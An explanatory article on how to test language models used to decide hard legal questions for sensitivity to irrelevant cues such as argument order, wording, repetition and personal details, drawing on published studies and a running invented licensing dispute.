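# What drives language models' decisions on hard legal questions, and how to test them for irrelevant influences

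## Hard legal questions and cues that should not matter

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text in reply to text. Lawyers use them for research and drafting, and some judges have begun to consult them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes two American examples. Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained", and Judge Joshua Deahl, in an animal-cruelty case, asked a model whether leaving a dog in a parked car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm it. Other proposals go much further and would have a model draft or make the decision in a court or government agency.

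Testers can measure a model's accuracy on legal questions that have settled answers, but not on questions that divide competent lawyers. To test a model on these harder questions, researchers change one detail that should not affect the outcome of a case, such as which side's argument comes first, and check whether the model picks a different winner.

### Questions without an answer key

In an invented dispute, a town's market regulations let the council revoke a stallholder's licence if she fails to trade for 28 days "without reasonable excuse". Dana Reyes closed her stall for six weeks to nurse her mother, who lived in another town. The council revoked her licence, and Reyes challenged the decision.

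The 28-day limit is what lawyers call a rule, because a calendar is enough to tell whether she broke it. "Reasonable excuse" is a standard, a general test that requires the decision-maker to weigh the circumstances. Two good lawyers could read the Reyes file and reach opposite conclusions. Standards are a large source of such disagreement, and so are ordinary words applied to borderline cases. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the example of an ambulance in a park that bans "vehicles". It also reports that a model, asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping, gave an unqualified yes to one prompt and the opposite answer to a different one.

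*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) defines a hard legal question as one on which competent legal experts are likely to disagree, so that it has no uncontroversial "ground truth" (verified correct answer). *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, also holds that many legal questions have several answers, which reflect different approaches to interpretation. Philosophers of law dispute whether hard questions have no right answer or one that is unknown. Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases have a right answer in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* allows that some disputes may be legally indeterminate, because the opposing arguments are legally equal or cannot be rationally ranked. In such disputes, a court could reach more than one outcome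 without being wrong.

To collect hard questions in bulk, researchers need a sign of disagreement that does not rest on their own opinion, so they use split decisions from appeal courts. A trial judge, tribunal or official makes the initial binding decision in a case, usually after establishing the facts. The loser may then be able to appeal to a higher court, which concentrates on the law. In the US federal Courts of Appeals, three judges typically sit together, and they sometimes divide two to one. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) distilled 500 questions from such cases in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, and Suttle and Lillis applied the method to 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The reasoning is that appeal judges are competent and want to get the answer right, so a dissent shows that competent people reached opposite conclusions on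 the same question.

The majority's ruling is a poor answer key for these cases. In a common-law system it becomes the law for later cases, but only because of the court's authority, and one judge voting differently would have reversed it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme expected a good model to match the majority only slightly more than half the time. The three leading models they tested, all from 2024, matched it in 46% to 54% of runs. A tester can learn almost nothing about the quality of the decisions from a score in that range.

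Split decisions are also an imperfect stand-in for hard questions. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) distinguishes three reasons judges divide: real ambiguity in the legal norms, complex facts, and a controversial social or political context for which judges may find no tailored legal explanation. Only the first fits the definition of a hard legal question neatly. A unanimous panel may also have found its case very hard. Researchers also exclude some split decisions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme dropped decisions under 10,000 characters, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, decisions over 50,000 characters, which are hard to summarize, and federal lawsuits based on state law.

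The larger gap in the evidence concerns decisions made below the appeal courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that in most cases the parties agree about the law and dispute who did what, when and to whom. If the council's inspector had logged Reyes's stall as shut for six weeks and she had produced receipts showing three, the dispute would be about whom to believe. Appeal summaries present the facts as settled, so tests built on them do not show how a model handles such disputes. Many losing parties also never appeal, because they lack the money or settle. In agencies, a single official often decides a licence, benefit or visa file, so there is no split vote to identify the difficult ones. This gap matters because some of the proposals would use models as first-instance decision-makers. A model swayed by argument order in appeal summaries would probably be swayed by it in benefits files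 too, but the appeal data cannot show how often.

### What the model receives, and what "judge" means

A prompt is the text that a user or program gives a model. In Suttle and Lillis's main experiment, the prompt contained the facts, the central legal issue, one argument for each party, and an instruction to decide as a court in that jurisdiction would and to put only the winner's name on the last line. Anything in a prompt can affect the output, including features that no lawyer would consider part of the case.

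Two settings also matter. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next word. At zero, it should always pick the most likely word and so give the same output for the same input, although commercial models do not always do this. A reasoning budget limits how much working text the model may generate before it answers. Suttle and Lillis, for example, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with budgets of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and settings, and a court that changed any of them would have reason to test again.

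Researchers use the word "judge" in two ways. In work on legal decisions, a judge model decides a case, such as whether Reyes or the council wins. In most of machine learning, "LLM-as-a-judge" means a model that grades another model's output. *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) uses a grader on legal material, and its prompt opens by telling the model that it is an impartial judge. But the model checks an answer against a source text and labels it complete, partial or incorrect, rather than deciding who wins a case. Findings about the reliability of graders do not carry over to judge models without separate evidence.

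Suttle and Lillis also distinguish deciding a case from judging a debate. A debate judge rewards the better performance, while a legal decision-maker has to settle the underlying question, which sometimes means ruling for the party whose lawyer argued worse.

### Relevant, irrelevant and contested features

Suppose we add to the Reyes file a decision from last year in which the national appeal court held that nursing a sick parent is a reasonable excuse for closing a stall. This is a precedent, an earlier court decision on a point of law that has authority over later cases. In common-law systems, a lower court must follow a higher court's precedent even if it thinks the higher court got the law wrong. The added precedent is plainly relevant, so it should be able to change a decision for the council into one for Reyes.

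A precedent should be able to change the decision, but it doesn't have to, because it binds only where the facts are the same in the respects that matter. A court may distinguish it by pointing to a difference between the cases and making a narrower ruling. If the parent in the earlier case lived in the stallholder's own home, the council can argue that the precedent doesn't cover a mother in another town. One decision that stays the same after the precedent is added therefore doesn't prove failure, though a model whose decisions stayed the same across hundreds of such additions would be evidence of it.

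The content of the parties' arguments is relevant too. Suttle and Lillis base this on the right to a fair hearing, which means little if the decision-maker cannot be persuaded by what it hears. They add that a judge who always sides with the most convincing advocate is also a bad judge. They built a measure of persuadability to address this tension.

If the documents stay the same, printing the council's argument before Reyes's instead of after it, or changing her surname to Clarke, alters nothing that bears on reasonable excuse, so the decision should not change. An irrelevant cue is a feature like these, which legally should not affect the outcome. Legal codes and guides list some of them. *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct*, an international code excerpted by the International Commission of Jurists, lists race, sex, religion, national origin, age, and social and economic status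 among the "irrelevant grounds". The UN's Economic and Social Council, in *Strengthening Basic Principles of Judicial Conduct* (2006), invited states to encourage their judiciaries to take the code into consideration. A surname is not on the list, but it can hint at several things that are. For public authorities, CLIC's *Relevant considerations & irrelevant considerations*, a guide from a Hong Kong legal-information service, names the decision-maker's own feelings as an invalid consideration. Neither list includes argument order, presumably because people drafting for human judges saw no need to mention it.

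Suppose instead that the file gains a sentence saying that the stall is Reyes's only income and that she has two small children. One lawyer will object that an excuse concerns why she stopped trading, so her finances are irrelevant. Another will answer that "reasonable" covers all the circumstances, including how harsh it is to lose a livelihood over a six-week break in trading. Both positions are defensible, so the sentence is a contested cue, a feature whose legal relevance is in dispute. If adding it changes the model's decision, the tester has learned something about how the model applies the standard, but the change does not show that the model made an error.

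The same detail can be relevant under one legal test and irrelevant under another. Had the regulations said only "28 days", with no clause about excuses, Reyes's children would be irrelevant to whether she broke the limit. Her poverty is even harder to classify, since economic status appears on the Bangalore list as a ground of bias, while hardship may be a proper consideration under a flexible standard. English administrative law has a comparable scheme. The UK Human Rights Blog (2020), discussing the Supreme Court's judgment in *R (Friends of the Earth Ltd) v Heathrow Airport Ltd* (2020), lists three classes of consideration: those a statute identifies, expressly or by implication, those it excludes, and those the decision-maker may choose whether to weigh. The third class matches contested cues only loosely, because lawyers agree that the official has a choice about considerations in that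 class but disagree about whether there is one with Reyes's children.

### What a flip proves

A counterfactual pair is two versions of a case that differ in only one feature. If Reyes wins when her argument comes first and loses when it comes second, the pair has flipped. The flip rate is the share of pairs that flip.

Software engineers separately developed the same method to deal with the oracle problem, their term for having no way to check whether an output is correct. In metamorphic testing, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, they run a program on several related inputs and check the relation between the outputs, without judging whether any single output is correct. The relation may require that the outputs stay the same or, as *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) puts it, that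 they change predictably.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the logic formally. Let $P$ be a relation between inputs, such as "same case, arguments in a different order", and let $Q$ be the relation that must then hold between the true answers, such as "same winner". A consistent model $f$ satisfies

$$P(x_1, x_2) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2)).$$

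Where $P$ holds and $Q$ fails, the model is wrong on at least one of the two inputs, though nobody can tell which. If there are only two possible winners, each flipped pair contains exactly one wrong decision, and each unflipped pair contains either none or two. A flip rate of $r$ on an irrelevant cue therefore means that the share of wrong decisions is between $r/2$ and $1 - r/2$. For example, if 20 pairs in 100 flip, at least 20 of the 200 decisions are wrong.

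This argument assumes that a right answer exists, as Fluri and colleagues do explicitly. It does not apply to legally indeterminate questions, because both outcomes may be permissible. Some questions may well be indeterminate. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that a legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model to the same question and found none of the analyses unsound. The answers differed in the weight given to the arguments, for instance on whether a limit on commercial speech went further than necessary.

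But a flip is still a fault even then, because two stallholders with identical legal positions have received opposite results for no legal reason. Courts take this seriously in human judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall Judge James Shull, whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed from the bench after he settled a hard child-custody question by tossing a coin. Either result might have been defensible on the merits, but the way he reached it was misconduct.

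An answer can flip for two reasons other than the cue. First, the edit may have changed more than the tester intended. Replacing "Reyes" with a company's name, for example, makes the excuse about a sick mother nonsensical. Fluri and colleagues checked their automatic paraphrases by hand for this reason, but acknowledged that some unsound ones may have remained. Second, the model may have changed its answer by chance. This is also a defect in a decision-maker, but a different one from sensitivity to argument order. To separate the two, testers need a baseline called repeat disagreement, which is the share of cases in which two runs on identical input name different winners.

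### Why a steady model may still be a bad one

Suppose a judge model always rules for the council, or whichever public body is in the case. Reordering the arguments or changing the name Reyes to Clarke would never change its decision, so its flip rate would be zero. The formula above would then place its share of wrong decisions between 0% and 100%, which gives no information about how often it is wrong.

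The problem shows up in practice when testers do have an answer key. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared paired checks with known correct labels on language tasks. In about 27% of test groups the paired check passed although the model's original answer was wrong. Roughly a fifth of groups failed the check, so about one pass in three concealed an error. (In another 11% the check failed although the original answer was right, most likely because the error was in the edited version.)

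Tests that check whether a decision changes in the expected direction catch some errors but miss others. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a model since superseded, for bail decisions on 1,560 real suspects, and gave each suspect ten altered criminal records that were clearly better or clearly worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The researchers could identify these errors without knowing who deserved bail. But a model that refused everybody would also have passed the test, because it would never become more lenient as the record got worse. The researchers suspected that the error rate was low because each file contained few facts, which made it easy for the model to apply simple rules that were consistent but not necessarily legally correct.

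Detecting a model that always sides with the council requires edits that should change some of its decisions. Testers can add the binding precedent to the Reyes file and a few hundred similar files, then count how many decisions for the council change. If none do, the model's consistency when arguments were reordered or names changed was not evidence of judgment.

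## Repeating, reordering and rewording the same case

A tester can start with the simplest test, which is to submit Dana Reyes's file again unchanged. If Reyes wins on one run and the council wins on the next, nothing in the case explains the difference. This repeat disagreement is the baseline for all the other tests.

In *United States v. Deleon*, the question was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) reports that Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The definitions varied a little but consistently required bodily contact or a physical device. (The court, with Newsom's agreement, held that the gun was enough.) The thirty similar definitions are some evidence that those models were steady on that phrase, but weak evidence about disputed cases, in which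 a model has to weigh two sets of arguments and name a winner.

Most people who consult a model never see this variation because, as Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman note in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, a chat window shows one answer from one model and hides the random process behind it. They also suspect that judges will turn to models mainly in hard cases, where judges are least sure and models may be more likely to fail. Newsom's account fits this hypothesis, since he had already puzzled for hours over the trampoline in the landscaping case before he opened ChatGPT.

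### Twenty runs of the same question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme ran the test on 500 hard legal questions. They had OpenAI's o1 model compress each split decision into five paragraphs, three for the facts and one for each side's strongest arguments. They told o1 to present the two sides with equal strength and not to hint at which had won. They also told it to change the names of people and companies, because the models under test had almost certainly seen the published opinions in training. The questions averaged 665 words. The researchers asked each model to think step by step about which party should prevail, then sent a follow-up message asking for a single clear answer.

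The researchers asked three leading models of late 2024 every question 20 times, for a total of 10,000 runs per model. They set the temperature to zero and adjusted every other available setting to make the answers more repeatable. For Gemini 1.5, for example, they allowed only the most likely token at each step. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 53 questions (10.6%), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini 1.5 on 252 (50.4%).

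They also gave 50 of the questions to o1, which generates long working text before it answers. OpenAI had fixed o1's temperature at 1, so some variation was certain. Yet o1 was unstable on only 14 of the 50 (28%, give or take 12 points), which probably makes it steadier than GPT-4o. The longer working text may be the reason, but the researchers could not check this.

Instability depended much more on the model than on the question. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance, and the correlations between the models' stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18. Longer questions were slightly less stable for Gemini 1.5, but length made no detectable difference for the other two. A court that wanted to reserve unstable questions for human judges therefore couldn't rely on a list made with one model to predict which questions would be unstable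 for another.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

A model at temperature zero picks the most likely token at each step, but the computed probabilities can differ slightly between runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the last digits of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

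Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest several ways this could affect a commercial model. The order of additions may vary from run to run. The provider may send identical requests to different machines, whose chips round slightly differently. Or it may split one request among several processors, whose workloads change from moment to moment. Providers do not publish enough detail for outsiders to tell which of these happens.

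A difference in the sixteenth digit matters only when two tokens are almost tied. But near ties can occur at many points in a legal analysis of several hundred words, and each token influences all the later ones. If one run continues a sentence about Reyes's mother with "however" and another with "moreover", the two analyses may end with different winners.

### How often two identical runs should disagree

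The share of unstable questions is awkward to use as a baseline because it grows with the number of runs. Suppose a model rules for Reyes in 95% of runs. The council will win at least once about 64% of the time in twenty runs but only 23% of the time in five, so the model would look much more stable to a tester who ran it fewer times.

Repeat disagreement does not have this problem. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its commoner answer in a case, so that $p$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Two independent runs agree if both give the commoner answer, which has probability $p^2$, or if both give the rarer one, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. They disagree with the remaining probability:

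$$1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p).$$

Two runs disagree 9.5% of the time when $p = 0.95$ and 50% of the time, the maximum, when $p = 0.5$.

Researchers often publish only the average of $p$ over many cases, and that does not fix the answer exactly. Call the average $m$. Disagreement is highest when every case is equally shaky, with $p = m$ throughout, and it then equals $2m(1-m)$. It is lowest when the model is certain in most cases and tosses a coin in the rest. The coin-toss cases must then make up a share $2(1-m)$ of the total to bring the average down to $m$, and since runs on them disagree half the time, the overall rate is $1-m$. Repeat disagreement $D$ therefore satisfies

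$$1-m \;\le\; D \;\le\; 2m(1-m).$$

For instance, if a model gives its usual answer in 90% of runs on average, two runs should disagree in 10% to 18% of cases.

By the same reasoning, the counts of unstable questions put bounds on how often two runs of the same question disagree. Two runs picked at random from twenty disagree 10% of the time if the answers split 19 to 1, and 53% if they split 10 to 10. Repeat disagreement over the 500 questions was therefore between 1% and 6% for Claude 3.5, between 4% and 23% for GPT-4o, and between 5% and 27% for Gemini 1.5. These ranges are calculated from the published counts; Blair-Stanek and Van Durme do not report them. The true values for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are probably well below the top of their ranges, because an unusually large number of their unstable questions fell just short of unanimity.

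More recently, Suttle and Lillis gave 20 judge set-ups the facts and legal issue of their 15 cases, without arguments from either side, and recorded how often each model returned its most common answer for the case. The average ranged from 71% for Magistral Small, a small open-weight model, to 97% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget. For the large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it was between 89% and 97%. This implies that two runs on the same case would disagree 3% to 6% of the time for the most consistent of these models and 11% to 20% of the time for the least consistent. These figures cannot be compared directly with those from 2024 because the cases and prompts differ, but they give no reason to skip repetition tests on newer models.

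With some models, a tester can also read $p$ directly. Scher extracted GPT-4 Turbo's internal probabilities instead of asking repeatedly, and argues that this measures the model's confidence more accurately. This method works well when the first token is the answer. When a model reasons at length first, the probability of the final name depends on the analysis in that run, so the tester has to go back to repeated runs.

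### Printing the other side first

Suttle and Lillis tested argument order by rerunning the trials in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had written the opposing arguments, this time with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. GPT-5.1 was a much more persuasive advocate than GPT-4o. Order should therefore matter less than it would between equally persuasive advocates, because a judge model that can identify the better argument has a basis for choosing it in either position.

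The reversal also helps distinguish a judge model that favours the first position from one that agrees with the court. The researchers explain that the original trials always presented the party that had won the real case as the first party, so a model that often chose that party could have been doing either. Once each party has appeared in both positions, a model that favours the first position would tend to choose whichever party is presented first, while one that agrees with the court would tend to choose the real winner in both positions.

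The winner changed least often with Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 11.2% of trials with either reasoning budget. It changed most often with GPT-5-nano, a small model running with minimal reasoning, in 57.8% of trials. The large commercial models all had rates below 19%.

Suttle and Lillis count eight set-ups with statistically significant position bias, three towards the first party and five towards the second. One of the eight appears to be an error. They list Gemini 3 Pro among those favouring the first party, but Google had withdrawn that model before the order test, so they used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. In their table, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first party in 51.3% of decisions, which is far from significant. Of the other seven set-ups, two favoured the first party (DeepSeek's reasoning model and the smaller Qwen3 model with thinking enabled) and five favoured the second (both settings of Claude Haiku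 4.5, the larger Qwen3 with thinking enabled, Magistral Small and Mistral Small).

To show that order, not chance, caused the flips, Suttle and Lillis compare the flip rates with the consistency figures from the runs without arguments. They conclude that reversing the order changes results substantially more than repetition does in almost all set-ups. But the comparison needs the formula above, because a model that gives its usual answer 92% of the time departs from it in only 8% of runs, while two of its runs can disagree nearly 15% of the time.

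The table below applies the correction to seven of the set-ups. The expected ranges and the counts in the last column are calculated from the published figures. When the same party wins in both orders, it wins once from first position and once from second. When a pair flips, the same position wins both times. The overall share of wins from first position therefore determines how many flips favoured first position and how many favoured second. The published proportions fit 116 pairs per set-up.

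| Judge model | Gives its usual answer (no arguments) | Expected repeat disagreement | Winner changed on reversal | Flips favouring first / second position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger budget | 97% | 3–6% | 18.1% | 3 / 18 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 94% | 6–11% | 25.9% | 4 / 26 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 93% | 7–13% | 17.2% | 11 / 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger budget | 92% | 8–15% | 11.2% | 8 / 5 |
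| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 89% | 11–20% | 13.8% | 11 / 5 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 28–40% | 57.8% | 35 / 32 |
| Magistral Small | 71% | 29–41% | 37.9% | 11 / 33 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ far more than their flip rates suggest. Noise alone could account for all 13 of Gemini's flips, which split fairly evenly between the two positions. Sonnet's flips look like a real bias towards the last argument. It was the most consistent of the 20 set-ups when the same case was repeated, but swapping the order of the arguments flipped its decisions at least three times as often as the variation between repeats would predict. Of its 21 flips, 18 favoured whichever party came second, whereas chance flips should divide about equally. Suttle and Lillis's test narrowly missed significance for this set-up, probably because it pooled all 232 decisions, including the 190 from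 pairs that never flipped.

A flip rate inside the expected range does not rule out position bias either. Magistral Small's flip rate of 37.9% alone could be noise, but 33 of its 44 flips went to the second position. GPT-5-nano's flips divide almost equally between the two positions, so it has no overall position bias, but it flips far too often for repetition to explain. Order probably pushes it towards the first party in some cases and towards the second in others, which a check of average position bias would miss.

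In 15 of the 20 set-ups the flip rate is above the top of the expected range, though in four of them by two points or less. The range may also be wrong, because the consistency figures come from prompts without arguments. Two competing arguments might make a case closer, which would increase disagreement between repeat runs, or they might settle it. The figures also appear to rest on only about a hundred runs over 15 cases, or six or seven per case, and small samples exaggerate consistency. If a model is equally likely to choose either side, seven runs will on average show a 66% majority for one of them. For noise to explain Sonnet's flip rate, its true consistency would have to be about 90% or lower, instead of 97%. An error that large is possible, but a much smaller one would be enough to explain the borderline set-ups. The right baseline would have been a second run of each prompt with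 the arguments in their original places, and any repeat of the experiment should include one.

### Asking the question in different words

A court clerk could end the prompt for the Reyes case with "Did she have a reasonable excuse?" or "Was her excuse unreasonable?" The file and the law are the same either way, so the model should pick the same winner.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this with 138 short insurance disputes. Each item gives a policy clause and a loss, and asks whether the policy covers the loss, given how ordinary English speakers would understand a key word. In one invented dispute, modelled on the landscaping case, a contractor called John installs a trampoline and later claims on a policy for "landscaping" work. They asked each question in nine ways. They offered the answers as "yes or no" and as "no or yes", asked whether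 John was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a positive or a negative statement, and gave two lettered options in either order. They scored each answer by its meaning for the claim, so a "no" to "is John not covered?" counted as a decision for John.

In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute (15 models and 138 disputes), the model gave both answers at least once. The largest Llama models, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were asked either whether they agreed that the claimant was covered or whether they agreed that the claimant was not covered. This change in wording shifted the share of decisions for the claimant by 44 percentage points in the basic version and by 46 points in the version trained to follow instructions.

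Anyone applying these results to courts should discount them somewhat, because much of the inconsistency came from the most awkward questions. Four of the nine wordings produced 67% of the minority answers, and three of those four involved disagreement, a negative statement, or both. People also stumble over questions like "do you disagree that John is not covered?", and a model's error there comes from misreading the question rather than from a different judgment about the insurance. But the other five wordings still gave a unanimous answer for only 33% of items, and even the smallest change, from "yes or no" to "no or yes", produced some minority answers.

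The choice of models also matters, because most of the 15 had little training beyond the initial stage on large amounts of text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Judge Newsom had argued that learning from a vast range of everyday writing makes models useful guides to ordinary meaning. They also read the answer from the first token, which left no room for reasoning. GPT-4, the most developed model in the group, was much steadier than the rest, giving the same answer to seven or eight of the nine wordings in 120 of the 138 disputes. They report that a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found GPT-5 "relatively robust" to wording when it used reasoning, though its answers still matched human judgments poorly.

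Some models seemed steady because they gave nearly every dispute the same answer, and Purushothama and colleagues compare them to stopped clocks. On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models each gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of those did so for all 138.

Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) used fewer disputes and far more wordings. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Choi took five contract scenarios from earlier work by Hoffman and Arbel, who had used 20 paraphrases, and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. The relative probability of the two possible answers moved considerably, across different models, training methods and ways of extracting the answer.

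The two designs have opposite weaknesses. Purushothama and colleagues hold the content fixed, but they use questions that nobody in a court would ask. Choi's paraphrases are closer to what different lawyers might write, but they sometimes change the wording substantially, and a paraphrase that changes the meaning of a contract might properly change the answer. Both designs find large effects, so neither weakness is likely to explain them away. Neither design uses split appeal decisions with arguments for both sides, so the size of the wording effect in that setting is still unknown.

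*LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber, 2025) describes Choi's test as the defining one for a judge. The article promotes Arbitrus, a rival product that sorts cases into categories instead of generating text, and reports that it was perfectly consistent on a small version of the test. The people who built Arbitrus also wrote the article, so the result needs independent confirmation. Even if the result holds, it doesn't show that Arbitrus decides cases well, because a program that always ruled for the council would also be perfectly consistent.

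Some evidence suggests that wording matters most when a decision is already difficult. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, reports tests in which models sorted items into categories. For ambiguous items, some models changed their answer nearly every time the testers altered the prompt template or the order of the categories. Sorting items is not the same as deciding a lawsuit, but the pattern is what one would expect if small changes affect only close decisions. If hard legal questions are close by nature, tests on easy ones will understate how much such changes affect answers to hard ones.

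Lawyers can also exploit a model's sensitivity to wording by trying twenty versions of a question in private and showing the court the one that produced the answer they wanted. *Contract MadLibs*, an essay by profhoffman that favours using models to interpret contracts, would deal with this through the adversarial process, with one side disclosing the model, version, prompt and settings, and the other running its own queries. That would expose a fragile answer. But if the two sides got opposite outputs from the same model, the judge would still have to decide the case without its help.

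### Steadier on repetition, more dependent on wording

Repeating a prompt is no substitute for rewording it, because a model can be steady under one test and unsteady under the other. Suppose two judge models each rule for Reyes half the time. One decides at random whatever the wording, while the other always rules for her under half of the wordings and always against her under the rest. Repeating a single prompt would reveal the first model's randomness but make the second look perfectly reliable.

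Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, show how lowering the temperature can turn one kind of model into the other. They model a close question with two wordings. One wording leans towards one answer by an amount $a$ and the other leans towards the opposite answer by the same amount. At temperature $T$, the probability of following the lean is

$$\sigma(a/T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a/T}}.$$

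When $a = 0.5$ and the temperature is 1, each wording produces its favoured answer about 62% of the time. Two runs disagree 47% of the time if they use the same wording and 53% of the time if they use different wordings, so the choice of wording hardly matters. If the temperature drops to 0.1 and $a$ stays the same, each wording produces its favoured answer more than 99% of the time. Runs with the same wording then disagree about 1% of the time, and runs with different wordings about 99% of the time. The question is as close as before, but the answer now depends on the wording rather than on chance.

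In their experiments, they found a milder version of this effect. They used models that compare and grade other models' outputs, so the numbers do not carry over to judge models. They tested one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, on 40 items, each with 48 wordings and in both orders. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, disagreement between identical runs fell from 35% to under 1%. The variation they attributed to wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054 on their scale. Agreement between differently worded prompts still rose from 57% to 71%, because there was much less random noise. But almost none of the remaining disagreement was due to chance, so repeating a prompt would not have revealed it.

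A court that sets its model's temperature to zero for consistency removes much of the visible randomness, but the model's decisions still depend, in a way that is harder to see, on the choices of whoever wrote the prompt.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

The obvious reply to all of this is to run each case many times, in both orders and with several wordings, and let the majority decide. For position bias the reply is a good one. Suppose the model would rule for Reyes with probability $q$ if order had no influence, and that coming second adds $b$ to a party's chances. Reyes wins with probability $q - b$ when her argument comes first and $q + b$ when it comes second. The average over equal numbers of both orders is

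$$\frac{(q-b)+(q+b)}{2} = q,$$

so the position effect cancels. Real effects may not be perfectly symmetrical, but a balanced design still ensures that neither party gets the better position more often. Telling the model to disregard order is a less dependable remedy. In one of CIP's experiments, an instruction meant to remove bias led the model to choose option "A" only 26.6% of the time, in a set-up that had been more balanced without it.

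Averaging also removes most of the chance variation in cases where the model usually reaches the same decision. If it rules for Reyes in 90% of runs, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but two majority votes of 11 runs each disagree less than 0.1% of the time.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes decisions in close cases only slightly more consistent. If the model rules for Reyes in 52% of runs, two single runs disagree about 50% of the time, two votes of 11 disagree 49% of the time, and two votes of 101 still disagree 45% of the time. Each vote would need roughly 1,700 runs for Reyes to win 95% of the time. A court with enough computing power could run that many and get a repeatable decision. But the decision would rest on a preference only two percentage points above an even split, which is smaller than the effects of order and wording that the averaging was meant to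 remove.

When the margin is that small, the choice of wordings can decide the case. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to ask whether Reyes had a reasonable excuse, or a neutral way to sample from one, whereas there are only two possible orders, so everyone agrees on what a balanced set of orders is. A set with more questions about whether her excuse was *unreasonable* might turn 52% into 48%. Running the same set of wordings more times would measure its bias more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

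Averaging also cannot remove influences that every version of the prompt shares. The three models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment agreed with each other in 70% to 79% of comparisons, much more often than they agreed with the courts. One explanation the researchers offer is that the five-paragraph summaries tilted each question towards one side, whereas the court had read the full record. If so, running the same summary a thousand times, in any order and with any closing question, would not remove the tilt. Similar training could also have given the models the same leanings, which a vote among them would not remove.

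Taking equal numbers of votes in each order produces ties. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran once in each order, the 21 flipped pairs in Suttle and Lillis's test would be split votes, or 18% of the total. More runs would break some of these ties, but not those where position decides every run. Feng and colleagues compared two rules for ties in groups of four votes, two from each order. One rule treated a two-two split as an abstention, and the other settled it by a coin toss. The choice of rule alone changed the measured effect of lower temperature on Qwen's accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

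A court would also need a rule for ties, and choosing one would be a legal decision rather than a technical one. It could send tied cases to a human judge, which makes sense if there are few enough of them. Or it could hold that a person who challenges an official decision must persuade the court, and so loses a tie. Under that rule, Reyes would lose whenever the order of the arguments decided the model's answer.

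## Changing personal and emotional details

Besides reversing the arguments in the Reyes file or rewording the question, a tester can change legally irrelevant facts. For example, the tester can make the stallholder a man or a member of an ethnic minority, or add to her file an emotional plea that has no bearing on the rule.

To test whether the stallholder's sex affects the decision, the tester replaces Dana with Daniel and changes every "she" and "her" that refers to the stallholder, but not those that refer to the mother. The rest of the prompt, including the order of the arguments, stays the same. The tester submits the two versions in separate conversations so that the model cannot compare them, and repeats each one. The tester then calculates the flip rate for a yes-or-no decision, as before, or the average difference between the paired versions for a number, such as a fine or a prison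 term.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, edited 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments in this way, but avoided edits that could change the legally correct outcome. Changing a defendant's age from 25 to 17, for example, would make the defendant a juvenile, so a shorter sentence would be legally correct rather than a sign of bias. The researchers therefore left defendants under 18 or over 75 out of the age test. They also left crimes such as bribe-taking by officials out of the occupation test, because the defendant's job is part of the offence.

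Some of the edits Hu and colleagues kept may also carry legal information. They point out that higher courts usually hear the more serious cases, so a model told that a high court is trying the case may infer that the crime was worse than the summary suggests. GLM 4, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 gave sentences 7% to 10% longer when a high court was hearing the case than when a primary court was. Hu and colleagues count the difference as bias, but a human reader might make the same inference.

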